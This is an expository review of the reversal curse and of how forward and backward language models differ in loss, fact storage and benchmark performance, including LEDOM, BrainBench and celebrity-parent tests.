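Jeon and colleagues describe storage that both arrangements share, while Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models store the two directions separately. The findings are mostly compatible because the two groups compared different things.

In Jeon and colleagues' model, the shared number is Y<sub>A,B</sub>, the support that B gives to the answer A. The model uses it for both "[blank] is B" and "B is [blank]", where the answer is A. The forward question "A is [blank]" has the answer B and uses a different number, Y<sub>B,A</sub>. Masked training increases both numbers because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. The model thus has two numbers for each fact, and can use each of them whether the known word is to the left or the right of the blank. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the forward question with the reverse question, and these also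 use separate numbers in this theory.

Their experiments also differ from those of Jeon and colleagues in ways that would make sharing harder to find. BERT uses absolute positions, which gave the weakest transfer in the one-layer test, and Gemma processes text only from left to right. Many of their training facts appeared in both orders, which makes separate entries more likely. Jeon and colleagues used LLaDA and Dream, which use RoPE, and fine-tuned them on one order only.

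Coda-Forno and colleagues found that hiding only the source did not reliably teach their bidirectional model the reverse answer, so they had to hide the target as well. This does not fit easily with the idea that the evidence for A given B is shared across positions, because hiding the source should then be enough. The position encoding might explain the result, but no one has repeated the test with RoPE or ALiBi.

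Deep diffusion models also seem to store facts in a more specific form than a single number for each pair of words. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) masked both names in a sentence, which made LLaDA lose the answer, and then restored parts of its internal state to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the first attention layer and the next eight feed-forward layers recovered 94% of the lost probability. Most of the first layer's effect came from mixing the wording of the relation into the position of the visible name. The feed-forward layers then used this mixture to look up the fact.

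The lookup therefore depends on the name, the wording and which of the two names is visible. The same process occurred at the second name when the first was hidden, which again suggests a separate entry for each direction. The dependence on wording could also explain He and colleagues' results. The model mixes different surrounding words into its representation of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name when it reads "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" than when it reads "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", so the question may only partly match what training stored.

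To test this, researchers could compare LLaDA's internal states for "[blank] is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is [blank]". Both prompts have the same answer, which avoids the main weakness of Coda-Forno and colleagues' comparison.

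## Why text is harder to predict backward

Forward and backward models also differ slightly in loss, and the way a network stores facts does not explain this gap. The first hint of the gap came from a human reader.

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) describes a game in which a player guesses an unfamiliar text letter by letter, trying again until each letter is right. In one version the player worked backward, guessing the letter before those already known. The first guess was right for 70 of 101 letters going forward and 66 of 101 going backward. Four letters took more than eight guesses going forward, compared with nine going backward. Shannon remarks that the backward game felt much harder, although the scores were only slightly worse.

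A difference of four first guesses could easily be due to chance. The game also had only one player, which is why Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) questioned Shannon's estimate of the entropy of English in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. Networks can play the same game on billions of tokens, which is enough to detect even a very small difference.

### Matched models on the same text

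Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on web text. Both models in a pair saw the same passages in the same order, but the backward model received each passage with its tokens reversed. In each passage, a start marker came before the first token the model read, so both models had to predict every token. Each model in the main pairs had 405 million weights, read 256 tokens at a time and trained on about 27 billion tokens.

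| Language | Forward loss | Backward loss | Forward perplexity | Backward perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 16.2 | 17.5 |

The backward loss is 0.76% higher than the forward loss in English and 2.65% higher in French. Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so backward perplexity is 2.2% higher in English and 7.7% higher in French. The gap appeared early in training and then stayed nearly constant to the end.

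The gap depends on how large the network is. Positive numbers here mean that the backward model did worse:

| Weights | Gap in English | Gap in French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | +0.10% | +0.63% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The smallest English model was slightly better at predicting text backward. So were the smallest English versions of the GRU and the LSTM, two older designs that read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. Larger versions of both were better forward. At 1.6 billion weights, the gap was wider still in German, Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, where it reached 2.81%. Size matters far more than direction. The French backward model with 405 million weights easily beat the forward model with 162 million.

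The gap also grew as Papadopoulos and colleagues lengthened the passages from 16 to 512 tokens. With passages of two tokens, a model would only have to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in either direction. The growth therefore suggests that the gap comes mostly from relationships between distant words. This would also explain why very small models hardly show the gap, since they make little use of distant words in either direction.

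Models predicted all eleven languages in the study better forward than backward. The languages include Tagalog, which usually puts the verb first, and Hebrew and Arabic, whose script runs from right to left but whose tokens the model still receives in spoken order. Grammar within the sentence therefore seems to matter little. Papadopoulos and colleagues cannot explain why the gap is much larger in French than in English.

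Most of these figures come from a single training run. For Greek, the team repeated the training four times and got a gap of 2.46%, give or take 0.18 points, so chance cannot account for gaps of that size. The English results are less certain. If English losses vary as much between runs as the Greek ones did (by about 0.005), the largest model's gap of 0.022 is real, but the second-smallest model's gap of +0.10% could be noise.

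Another possible cause was the tokenizer. It builds its vocabulary by merging characters that often occur next to each other, and it had learned these merges from text in the normal order. Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed the Greek and French texts character by character, built new tokenizers from the reversed text and retrained the models. The forward advantage was almost unchanged.

Luo and colleagues object that a new tokenizer splits the text into different tokens, so the losses before and after the change are not comparable. This is correct, but it affects only the check with the new tokenizer, because both directions used the same tokenizer in the main experiments.

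### Forward, backward and scrambled

In a stricter version of the comparison, Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They used three model sizes and three token orders, with three random initializations for each combination. The tokens ran forward, backward, or in a fixed scramble that rearranged every 1,024-token passage in the same way. By the chain rule, exact models would have the same perplexity in all three orders.

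The forward and backward models had similar perplexities on 9,413 held-out passages, with a correlation of 0.995, but the forward models were consistently slightly better. The average advantage was 0.19 standard deviations of the passage-to-passage differences at 124 million weights, 0.42 at 355 million and 0.67 at 774 million. If those differences follow a bell curve, the forward model had lower perplexity on about 58% of passages at the smallest size and 75% at the largest. The scrambled models were worse than both by more than two standard deviations at every size.

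Scrambling puts neighboring words far apart, and differently at each position. Luo and colleagues found that the forward and backward models attended mostly to nearby tokens and to those at the far end of the passage. The scrambled models spread their attention much more evenly, especially in the early and middle layers. Luo and colleagues attribute the differences in perplexity to these attention patterns.

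That is a good explanation for the scrambled models, but it is less convincing for the gap between forward and backward models. Those two had similar attention patterns, and the team did not alter the attention to test whether the gap would change. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found the gap in GRUs and LSTMs, which have no attention.

### Larger models and code

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained forward and backward models with 2 and 7 billion weights on 435 billion tokens. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. The effect therefore also appears in larger models, but its exact size there is unclear because the paper plots the losses without giving final values. The training data included 48 billion tokens of code, but the paper does not report a separate loss for it. It is still an open question whether code alone is harder to predict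 backward.

*Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that forward and backward models trained from scratch reach similar losses, including in German and Arabic. Papadopoulos and colleagues found gaps of 1.46% and 1.91% in those two languages, or about 0.05 and 0.07 on losses above 3. Loss curves that close together look the same on most plots, so the apparent contradiction between the two studies may come mostly from different standards for calling losses similar.

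### Multiplying is easier than factoring

In the example of the 81 one-digit products, exact forward and backward models have the same total loss, 4.39, but it is distributed differently over the tokens. The forward model's loss is all on the factors, while the backward model's loss averages 3.51 on the answer and 0.88 on the second factor. Total loss can differ between directions only because real networks are inexact, and more so in one direction.

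Papadopoulos and colleagues made this happen with larger numbers. They generated 100 million lines, each giving two prime numbers below 100,000, the smaller one first, and then their product. There are 9,592 such primes, and choosing an ordered pair at random involves 17.64 nats of uncertainty (the nat is the unit of the losses above). No model can have a lower average loss than that on a whole line. These are the losses of a 405-million-weight model trained in each direction:

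| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model, forward | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.64 |
| Trained model, forward | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Exact model, backward | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Trained model, backward | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

(Papadopoulos and colleagues give the last total as 30.2, but their three figures add up to about 30.0.)

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible and lost 4.55 nats because it had not fully learned to multiply. The backward model lost about 12.3 nats. Roughly 3.9 of these came from the product, because the model did not learn which numbers are products of two primes. Another 8.4 came from the larger prime, because the model learned almost nothing about it from the product. Given both the product and the larger prime, the model could find the smaller prime by division, and it lost only 0.02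 nats there.

Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote each product with its last digit first, the order in which long multiplication produces the digits. This layout helped the forward model somewhat, but factoring remains hard in any layout.

Luo and colleagues reject the experiment because they think it compares two logical tasks, multiplying and factoring, instead of reversing the order of the tokens. That appears to be a misreading, because the backward model was trained on the same lines as the forward model, with the tokens in reverse order.

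*From Entropy to Epiplexity* adds two cases. One uses a row of binary cells that a simple rule updates eight times. Running the rule forward is easy, but mathematicians believe running it in reverse is hard. A transformer reached the lowest possible loss when the starting row came first, but not when the final row did. The other uses records of chess games. The loss was higher when the final position came before the moves than when it came after, because a model can work out the position from the moves by following the rules but has to guess the moves from the position. This gap vanished when the models were trained with little computing power, probably because they had learned only surface patterns that are the same in both orders. Papadopoulos and colleagues' smallest models may also have learned only such patterns.

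Some ordinary text resembles these cases. A worked exercise gives the numbers before the result, and a program's output follows from its code. But most newspaper sentences don't come from calculations that are hard to undo. If such calculations caused the gap in English, the gap should be concentrated in a small share of passages. Papadopoulos and colleagues report only averages for natural language, so their results don't show which words are harder to predict backward.

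### Simple rules with complicated inverses

Their other explanation uses an easier problem than factoring. Suppose a text consists of a string of bits followed by a second string derived from it. The rule copies the first bit, then writes 1 for each later bit that differs from the one before it and 0 for each that doesn't, so 1011 becomes 1110. Each new bit depends on at most two old ones. Recovering the old bits from the new ones takes more work, because the last old bit depends on whether the second string has an odd or even number of ones.

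Writing the rule and its inverse as matrices makes the difference visible. Each row shows which input bits determine one output bit, and the arithmetic is modulo 2:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rule has seven ones and its inverse has ten. For strings of thirty bits, the counts are 59 and 465. A matrix with few ones is called sparse, and the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually less sparse. Papadopoulos and colleagues confirmed this with random 30-by-30 matrices, whose inverses quickly filled up until about half their entries were ones.

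The number of ones is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a model that predicts one bit at a time can use the bits it has already recovered. In the example, once the backward model has the last bit, it needs only one more comparison to get the bit before it.

Transformers did learn sparse rules more easily than dense ones. The researchers then tested whether a forward model also adapts faster when a rule changes. They trained a forward and a backward model on a sparse rule for 20-bit strings until both had nearly mastered it. Then they changed a few entries of the rule's matrix and trained both models for another 400 steps. With two entries changed, the forward model's loss was 0.347 and the backward model's was 0.353, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With six changed, the losses were 0.367 and 0.387, a difference slightly larger than that variation. This is weak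 evidence for the expected forward advantage.

Sparsity can explain why there is a gap, but not why it favors the forward direction in every language. The inverse of a dense rule can be sparse, and a language built on such rules would be easier to predict backward. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore add an explanation based on communication. In their example, Alice wants to teach Bob a new way of speaking, and Bob learns by predicting what comes next. She will succeed only if the change is simple when read forward. Carol, an alien who predicts backward, will usually find the same change more complicated. Over time, languages would collect patterns that are simple to predict forward.

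This explanation is plausible, since people write and speak for an audience that reads or hears the words in order. It is also speculative, because it uses no linguistic data and the matrices are a very simplified model of a language. If it is right, data that nobody composed for a listener, such as image files, should not generally be easier to predict in one direction than the other. Papadopoulos and colleagues list image files among the cases they would like to see tested.

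### Equal uncertainty, unequal memory

A sequence can also be harder to predict in one direction because the predictor has to remember more. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) studies random processes and treats two pasts as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about the future. The memory required for prediction is the entropy of these states, which is the average number of bits needed to record the current one. This number can differ between the two directions even though the unpredictability per symbol is the same in both.

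In one example, an endless string is made of three blocks in random order: 11 half of the time, 001 a quarter of the time and 011 a quarter of the time. Someone reading forward has to distinguish three situations: a new block is about to start, the reader has just seen the 0 that opens a block, or only the final 1 of a block is left. These occur 40%, 20% and 40% of the time, so keeping track of them takes 1.52 bits.

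A backward reader reaches the end of each block first, and that digit is always a 1. If the next digit is also a 1, the block may be a complete 11, or it may be 011 with its 0 still to come. The reader has to track this uncertainty as a separate situation. That makes four situations, with frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and tracking them takes 1.85 bits of memory. The next digit is equally unpredictable in both directions, at 0.6 bits on average, but reading backward takes 0.3245 bits more memory, the same difference as in an example from Crutchfield and colleagues.

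No step in this process is hard to compute, so a gap between forward and backward prediction can arise without a hard problem like factoring. But nobody has shown that English takes more memory to predict backward, and the results from recurrent networks are weak evidence against it. A GRU or an LSTM has to store everything it has read in a fixed-size state, so if backward prediction took more memory, the smallest networks should struggle with it most. In English, the smallest ones did slightly better backward, though they may have been too weak to use the distant words that cause the difference.

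### Explanations that don't work

Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of language. They claim that the words before a given word reveal more about it, on average, than the words after it. This can't be true for whole texts because, as they note themselves, the best possible loss is the same in both directions. Networks may be better at using the information in earlier words, but this would still need explaining.

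*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* makes the opposite mistake and predicts that forward and backward training should give indistinguishable learning curves. Its proof reverses both the text and the causal mask, so the network still predicts the words in their original order and gets the same loss. The proof therefore does not apply to a network that predicts the words in reverse order, which is what Papadopoulos and colleagues measured.

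The same paper notes that English is not statistically reversible, meaning that reversed English looks nothing like English. That alone doesn't create a gap in predictability either. The endless sequence ABCABC... is easy to tell from its reversal, CBACBA..., yet both are perfectly predictable after the first letter.

A related measurement gives one forward model a text in both orders and compares the probabilities. This measures how unfamiliar reversed text is to a model that has learned normal text, not how well a model could learn to predict backward. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) distinguishes this from the comparison of two trained models, and notes that when a text is reversed token by token, the score mostly reflects the loss of grammar.

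Hard calculations, sparse rules and memory could each explain the gap between forward and backward losses, and all three are consistent with its growth as the context gets longer. But no one has tied any of them to particular words in real text. Sparse rules are the best candidate for ordinary prose because they assume the least about it. One test would be to compare forward and backward losses on the same passages. The sparse-rule explanation would gain support if the difference came mainly from places where a later sentence follows from an earlier one by a simple step, while hard calculations would be the better explanation if it came mainly from arithmetic and program output.

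### Why the gap is not a mild form of the reversal curse

The reversal curse is a separate problem from the difficulty of predicting text backward, because it occurs even when both directions are equally easy to learn. Suppose we pair 1,000 invented women with 1,000 invented men at random and write one sentence for each couple, such as "Alice's husband is Bob". An exact forward model has a loss of 6.91 on the wife and zero on the husband, and for an exact backward model these losses are swapped. Neither direction requires a calculation or a more complicated rule, so matched networks should learn the list equally well. The forward model still cannot name Bob's wife, and the one-layer transformer that Zhu, Huang and colleagues analyzed fails in the same way.

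With the prime numbers, by contrast, the gap is very large even though the backward model did not lack training examples. It trained on 100 million lines in which it saw the product first, and it still could not find the factors. More such lines would not have taught it to factor, whereas training on facts in the missing order removes the reversal curse for those facts.

The gap between forward and backward prediction is also much smaller than the failure in Berglund and colleagues' reverse test of GPT-3. In English, the backward model's loss is 0.022 higher per token, or 0.22 over a ten-token sentence. In the reverse test, the correct names had an average log probability of −10.47, so the failure on a single answer is more than 400 times the average gap per token.

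For the same reason, the gap between forward and backward prediction is not a useful indicator of the reversal curse. The gap is more than three times as large in French as in English, but this is no reason to expect French models to fail more often on reversed facts. Those failures depend on which name comes first in the French sentences.

A backward model reads "Alice's husband is Bob" from the right, so it learns to predict Alice after seeing Bob. A forward model gets no such training from that sentence, even though its loss on text in general is slightly lower. Golovneva and colleagues describe reversed text as about as hard to predict as normal text, and training on it still taught their models to answer reverse questions. Making backward prediction exactly as accurate as forward prediction would not make a model trained only forward any better at naming Bob's wife.

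## Models trained to read from right to left

Developers usually train a right-to-left model, or backward model, from scratch on reversed text. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* describes an attempt to retrain Llama 2, a model already trained from left to right, on reversed text. The model's loss on reversed text fell quickly but stayed above the loss on normal text.

A user gives a backward model the end of a text, and the model writes what came before, last word first. Software then puts the output back into reading order. Yin and colleagues gave their backward model, LEDOM, a closing sentence about a man named Mike who left his job to start a business, and the model wrote a preceding paragraph about his schooling and his work at a bank. A backward model can't continue a text from its beginning. To get an answer, the user has to arrange the text so that the answer comes before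 the question.

### The mirror image of the reversal curse

A backward model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" learns to produce Alice from Bob. It should not learn to produce Bob from Alice, because it predicts his name before it has seen hers:

| | Given Alice, produce Bob | Given Bob, produce Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Forward model | "Alice's husband is [blank]": trained | "Bob's wife is [blank]": not trained |
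| Backward model | "[blank]'s wife is Alice": not trained | "[blank]'s husband is Bob": trained |

A backward model trained on normal text is the same as a forward model trained on reversed text, as Sahasrabudhe (2025) states formally in *Reversal Invariance*. The backward model sees Bob's name first, so its failure to produce him from Alice should be as complete as GPT-3's was. Zhu and colleagues' finding that models fail because of word order, even when they have learned the inverse relation, is consistent with this. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar in *Reversal Blessing*, where they picture a forward model's knowledge as a graph with arrows from earlier names to later ones, and a backward model's as the same graph with the arrows reversed.

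There seems to be no published test of this prediction. Yin and colleagues write that LEDOM resolves the reversal curse, but their evidence is a single example in which it completed "is the author of Harry Potter" with "J.K. Rowling". Many sentences on the web name Rowling before the book, so a backward model gets direct practice at predicting her name from the title. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on a mixture of normal and reversed text, but not on reversed text alone. A proper test would train a backward model on sentences about invented couples, always naming the wife first, and then ask it to name each wife's husband.

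### Equal accuracy at a higher perplexity

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 124, 355 and 774 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. At each size, they trained one model on normal text and another on the same text reversed letter by letter. They tested the models on BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts published after the training papers. Neuroscientists had written a second version of each abstract with a different result, such as a decrease instead of an increase. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

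Human experts score 63.4% on this test. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) had already reported 63% for a forward model of the smallest size. The backward models had higher perplexity than the forward models at every size, both on held-out papers and on the test abstracts. They still chose the correct abstract slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The largest forward and backward models both scored higher than the experts.

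With only 200 items, a single model's score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the two kinds of model could still differ by a few points. The perplexities are also hard to compare because each direction had its own tokenizer. Luo and colleagues' 2025 comparison used one tokenizer for both directions, and accuracy on BrainBench was again broadly similar.

A backward model can have higher perplexity than a forward model and still do as well on BrainBench, because BrainBench compares two texts under the same model. Suppose a forward model has a total loss of 600 on the original abstract and 602 on an altered version of the same length. A backward model with losses of 606 and 608 has higher perplexity but favors the original by the same margin of 2. Most of the loss on an abstract comes from wording that both versions share, while the choice depends on the altered words and how well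 they fit with the rest. A small difference in perplexity between a forward and a backward model therefore doesn't show which one has learned more neuroscience.

BrainBench can't detect the reversal curse in either kind of model. It scores whole texts, and in principle the direction of prediction doesn't affect those scores. It also presents both results, so it tests recognition rather than recall.

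### LEDOM on general benchmarks

LEDOM's training data was about two-thirds general web text and a quarter mathematics, and the rest was code. Yin and colleagues tested both of its sizes against the matching forward models. For the benchmarks, they reversed the questions and worked examples as well. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Forward, 2 billion | LEDOM, 2 billion | Forward, 7 billion | LEDOM, 7 billion |
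|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 57.4 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 62.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 55.2 | 53.3 | 58.3 | 53.0 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 37.8 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 23.0 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.4 | 23.6 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| TriviaQA | 40.2 | 19.8 | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 11.6 | 5.6 | 19.3 | 14.3 |
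| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.0 | 1.7 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.5 | 2.4 | 13.4 | 1.2 |

LEDOM's wins on BoolQ and OpenBookQA are weak evidence that it understands meaning as well as a forward model does, although Yin and colleagues cite them as signs of this. Guessing would give 25% on OpenBookQA, so neither model had learned to do that task. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model could match the smaller LEDOM by always answering yes. The larger LEDOM's 37.8% is almost exactly the score a model would get by always answering no. HellaSwag is better evidence, because both models score far above chance and LEDOM is only a few points behind.

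The mathematics test put LEDOM at a disadvantage. Forward models do better on such problems when they write out the steps before the answer. LEDOM wrote from right to left, so it had to produce the answer before the steps.

Yin and colleagues attribute the low trivia scores to the way texts state facts, with the entity before its attributes, as in "Paris is the capital of France". But a backward model reads the attributes before predicting the entity, so this order should help it name the capital of France. A likelier cause is that quizzes usually print the question before the answer. Unlike a forward model, a backward model therefore gets practice at guessing questions from answers rather than answering questions.

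### When backward scoring wins at multiple choice

Guessing the question can be useful in itself. Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, trained matched forward and backward models on 350 billion tokens and tested them on eleven multiple-choice benchmarks. For a question *q* and a possible answer *a* of *N* tokens, they used these scores:

$$\text{forward: }\frac{1}{N}\ln P^{\rightarrow}(a\mid q),\qquad \text{backward: }\ln P^{\leftarrow}(q\mid a).$$

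The forward model picks the answer that is most likely after the question, and the backward model picks the answer that makes the question most likely. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Benchmark | Forward, 2 billion | Backward, 2 billion | Forward, 8 billion | Backward, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.4 | **28.8** | 25.0 | **31.7** |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.9 | **45.1** | 39.2 | **45.0** |
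| OpenBookQA | 42.4 | **44.4** | 45.0 | **48.4** |
| LogiQA | 28.0 | **31.5** | 30.0 | **31.0** |
| Social IQA | **42.8** | 42.2 | **44.6** | 43.5 |
| MMLU | **34.6** | 34.4 | **38.9** | 37.1 |
| MathQA | **26.8** | 24.9 | **28.8** | 25.3 |
| WinoGrande | **60.9** | 54.9 | **65.8** | 54.7 |
| ARC | **60.7** | 52.3 | **68.3** | 56.2 |
| PIQA | **74.5** | 57.1 | **77.8** | 59.1 |
| HellaSwag | **60.6** | 42.2 | **71.6** | 49.2 |

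The backward models scored higher than the forward models on the same four benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues trained on a different data set. But they scored lower on the other seven, some by a wide margin. At 8 billion parameters, the backward model averaged 43.8% and the forward model 48.6%.

The first of Zhang and colleagues' three explanations is that a forward model can split probability between the right answer and similar words that aren't among the options. In their example, the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat". A forward model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4, so it picks "cat". The backward model assigns the question a probability of 0.9 given "dog" and 0.4 given "cat", so it picks "dog".

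A forward model could make the same correction. In the example, "dog" has a probability of 0.2 and "cat" 0.6 before the model sees the question. The question raises the probability of "dog" by half and lowers that of "cat" by a third, so ranking the answers by this change also favors "dog". Zhang and colleagues did not score their forward models this way, but they did try adding the answer's own probability to the backward score, as Bayes' rule requires, and adjusting for length. With this score, the 2-billion-weight backward model kept its lead over the forward model only on LogiQA. It tied on TruthfulQA and fell behind on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring how common an answer is, and little from reading backward.

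The other two possible explanations are that one direction requires a harder calculation and that one direction leaves more uncertainty about what to predict. Zhang and colleagues favor the second, and their rough estimates of uncertainty match the results on most benchmarks. The exceptions are OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, two of the four benchmarks on which the backward models scored higher.

They also trained models only on four-digit multiplications. When the factors came first, the forward model chose the correct product from four options 99.8% of the time and the backward model 59.7%. When the product came first, the backward model scored 100% and the forward model 97.8%. In each case, the model that read the factors before the product did better. The backward model scored only 60.9% even when it had to predict just one factor from the product and the other factor, which leaves a single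 correct answer, so uncertainty doesn't explain its 59.7%. It produced the right factor from the correct product 82.1% of the time, but it also produced that factor from 30.2% of the wrong products, which differed from the correct one by a single digit. This made the options hard to tell apart.

### Judging an answer by how well it predicts the question

A backward model can also help choose among a forward model's answers. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 write 16 answers to each of 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a test of chatbots. Another model scored the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether the top-scoring answer was better than one GPT-4 had written. The researchers used the same kind of scoring to find the sentence in a news article that supports a given summary sentence, and to find documents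 that answer a query.

They compared three scorers. The first is a forward model that measures how likely the candidate is, given the question or query. The second is a forward model with a prompt that asks it to predict the question from the candidate. The third is a backward model that does the same thing without needing such a trick. Higher numbers are better throughout:

| Task and measure | Forward, candidate from question | Forward, question from candidate | Backward, question from candidate |
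|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 24.3 | 29.2 | 32.4 |
| News citations, similarity to the summary | 9.3 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| Web search (MS MARCO), ranking quality | 53.0 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Medical search (NFCorpus), ranking quality | 3.9 | 48.1 | 43.2 |

A single unselected answer from Gemini won 24.4% of the time, so selecting answers with the first scorer didn't help on AlpacaEval. Predicting the question accounts for about 5 of the 8 points between the first and last columns, and training backward accounts for the other 3. Without the adjustment for length, the gap between the last two scorers is only 1.7 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3.

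The citation task shows even more clearly that what the model predicts matters more than the direction it reads in. A backward model that scored the article sentences given the summary did as badly as the forward one, at 7.6. Some sentences are much more probable than others even without the summary, so a short or predictable one can score highest regardless of the summary. If the model predicts the summary instead, it scores the same text every time, so the comparison is fair.

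Yerram and colleagues also tried to catch disguised harmful requests by having models write possible questions from a chatbot's response. They blocked the response if a safety filter rejected enough of these questions. At the most sensitive setting, the backward model caught 47% of disguised requests that had all passed the filter. It wrongly blocked 8% of easy harmless questions and none of the difficult ones. A forward model with a suitable prompt caught 64% of the disguised requests, but it blocked 17% of the difficult harmless questions.

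Yin and colleagues applied reverse scoring to mathematics. They fine-tuned LEDOM on 100,000 worked problems and combined its score for the problem, given a solution, with the forward model's score for the solution. Three forward models each wrote 64 solutions per problem. Choosing among these by the combined score raised accuracy on the two larger benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.8 points over each model's single most likely solution. Yin and colleagues emphasize a gain of 6.6 points on the AIME 2024 competition, which amounts to two problems out of 30. They did not compare the method with choosing by the forward score alone or taking the most common answer, so it is unclear how much LEDOM contributed.

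They also prove that the combined score penalizes invented reasoning, but the proof assumes that such reasoning predicts the problem less well than correct reasoning does, which often isn't true. For example, the false answer "The first president of the United States was Benjamin Franklin" predicts the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" about as well as the correct answer does. Reverse scoring can detect an answer that ignores part of the question, but it is a poor test of whether a relevant answer is true.

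## Testing what pretrained models know in both directions

Researchers testing a finished commercial model can only ask about real facts in both directions and compare the scores. A difference may come from the order in which the two names appear in the training text, but it may also come from how famous the names are or how the researchers chose and scored their questions.

### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

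In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mothers and fathers of the 1,000 most popular people on the film site IMDb. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which gave the team 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. When they asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity for 33% of the pairs.

These two percentages have different bases. The 79% is a share of about 2,000 questions, while the 33% is a share of the pairs GPT-4 itself supplied, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction.

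Choosing pairs that the model already gets right in one direction can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in each direction, and success in one direction has nothing to do with success in the other. If a researcher keeps only the pairs that the model got right going forward, the scores are 100% forward and 60% in reverse. Keeping only the pairs it got right in reverse would give the opposite result. A fairer test would take its pairs from a database instead of selecting them by the model's answers.

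Berglund and colleagues also worried that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, so they tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, on the same pairs. The Llama models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. This result makes selection a less likely explanation too, because the Llama models had not supplied the pairs.

A parent may have several children, so GPT-4 got ten attempts at each reverse question and passed if it named the celebrity at least once. This scoring was generous, since a model that gave the right name in only 4% of its attempts would pass about a third of the questions. GPT-4 was probably more consistent than that, because the paper also reports a score of 28%, apparently the average over all attempts.

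The prompt may have pushed the score in either direction. It told the model to answer "I don't know" where appropriate and gave an example about a woman who is not a public figure, so GPT-4 may have learned to decline questions about obscure people. On the other hand, a model can guess from the surname that a child of Karen Lawrence is Jennifer Lawrence, but it can't guess the first name of Jennifer's mother that way.

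Differences in fame are the most serious problem. Far more text mentions Tom Cruise than his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so a model may fail to name Pfeiffer's son because it has learned almost nothing about her. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage and siblinghood. It used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and then swapped the names.

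The researchers mainly tested OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training text, and counted how often each name occurred in an 11-terabyte collection of that text. When one name was very common and the other much rarer, the model accepted more of the true statements when the common name came first. When both names were common, their order made no significant difference.

Fame can therefore matter even when the model doesn't have to produce a name. But the counts don't show which name came first in the text, and an article about the Maradona family probably starts with Diego. The comparison also uses only true statements, so the model may just be more likely to say yes when a question opens with a famous name. Celebrities are usually much more famous than their parents, so a test of direction should at least use pairs of similar fame.

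### How WikiProfile separates storing from knowing

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues use a larger and more careful test called WikiProfile. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which most developers probably include in their training text. The source is whichever entity comes first in the paragraph. Each fact has ten questions, as in this example about a Scottish band:

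| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The article's text up to the bassist's name, for the model to complete |
| Forward ("direct") | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Reverse | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Multiple choice | 4 | The forward and reverse questions again, each with four options |

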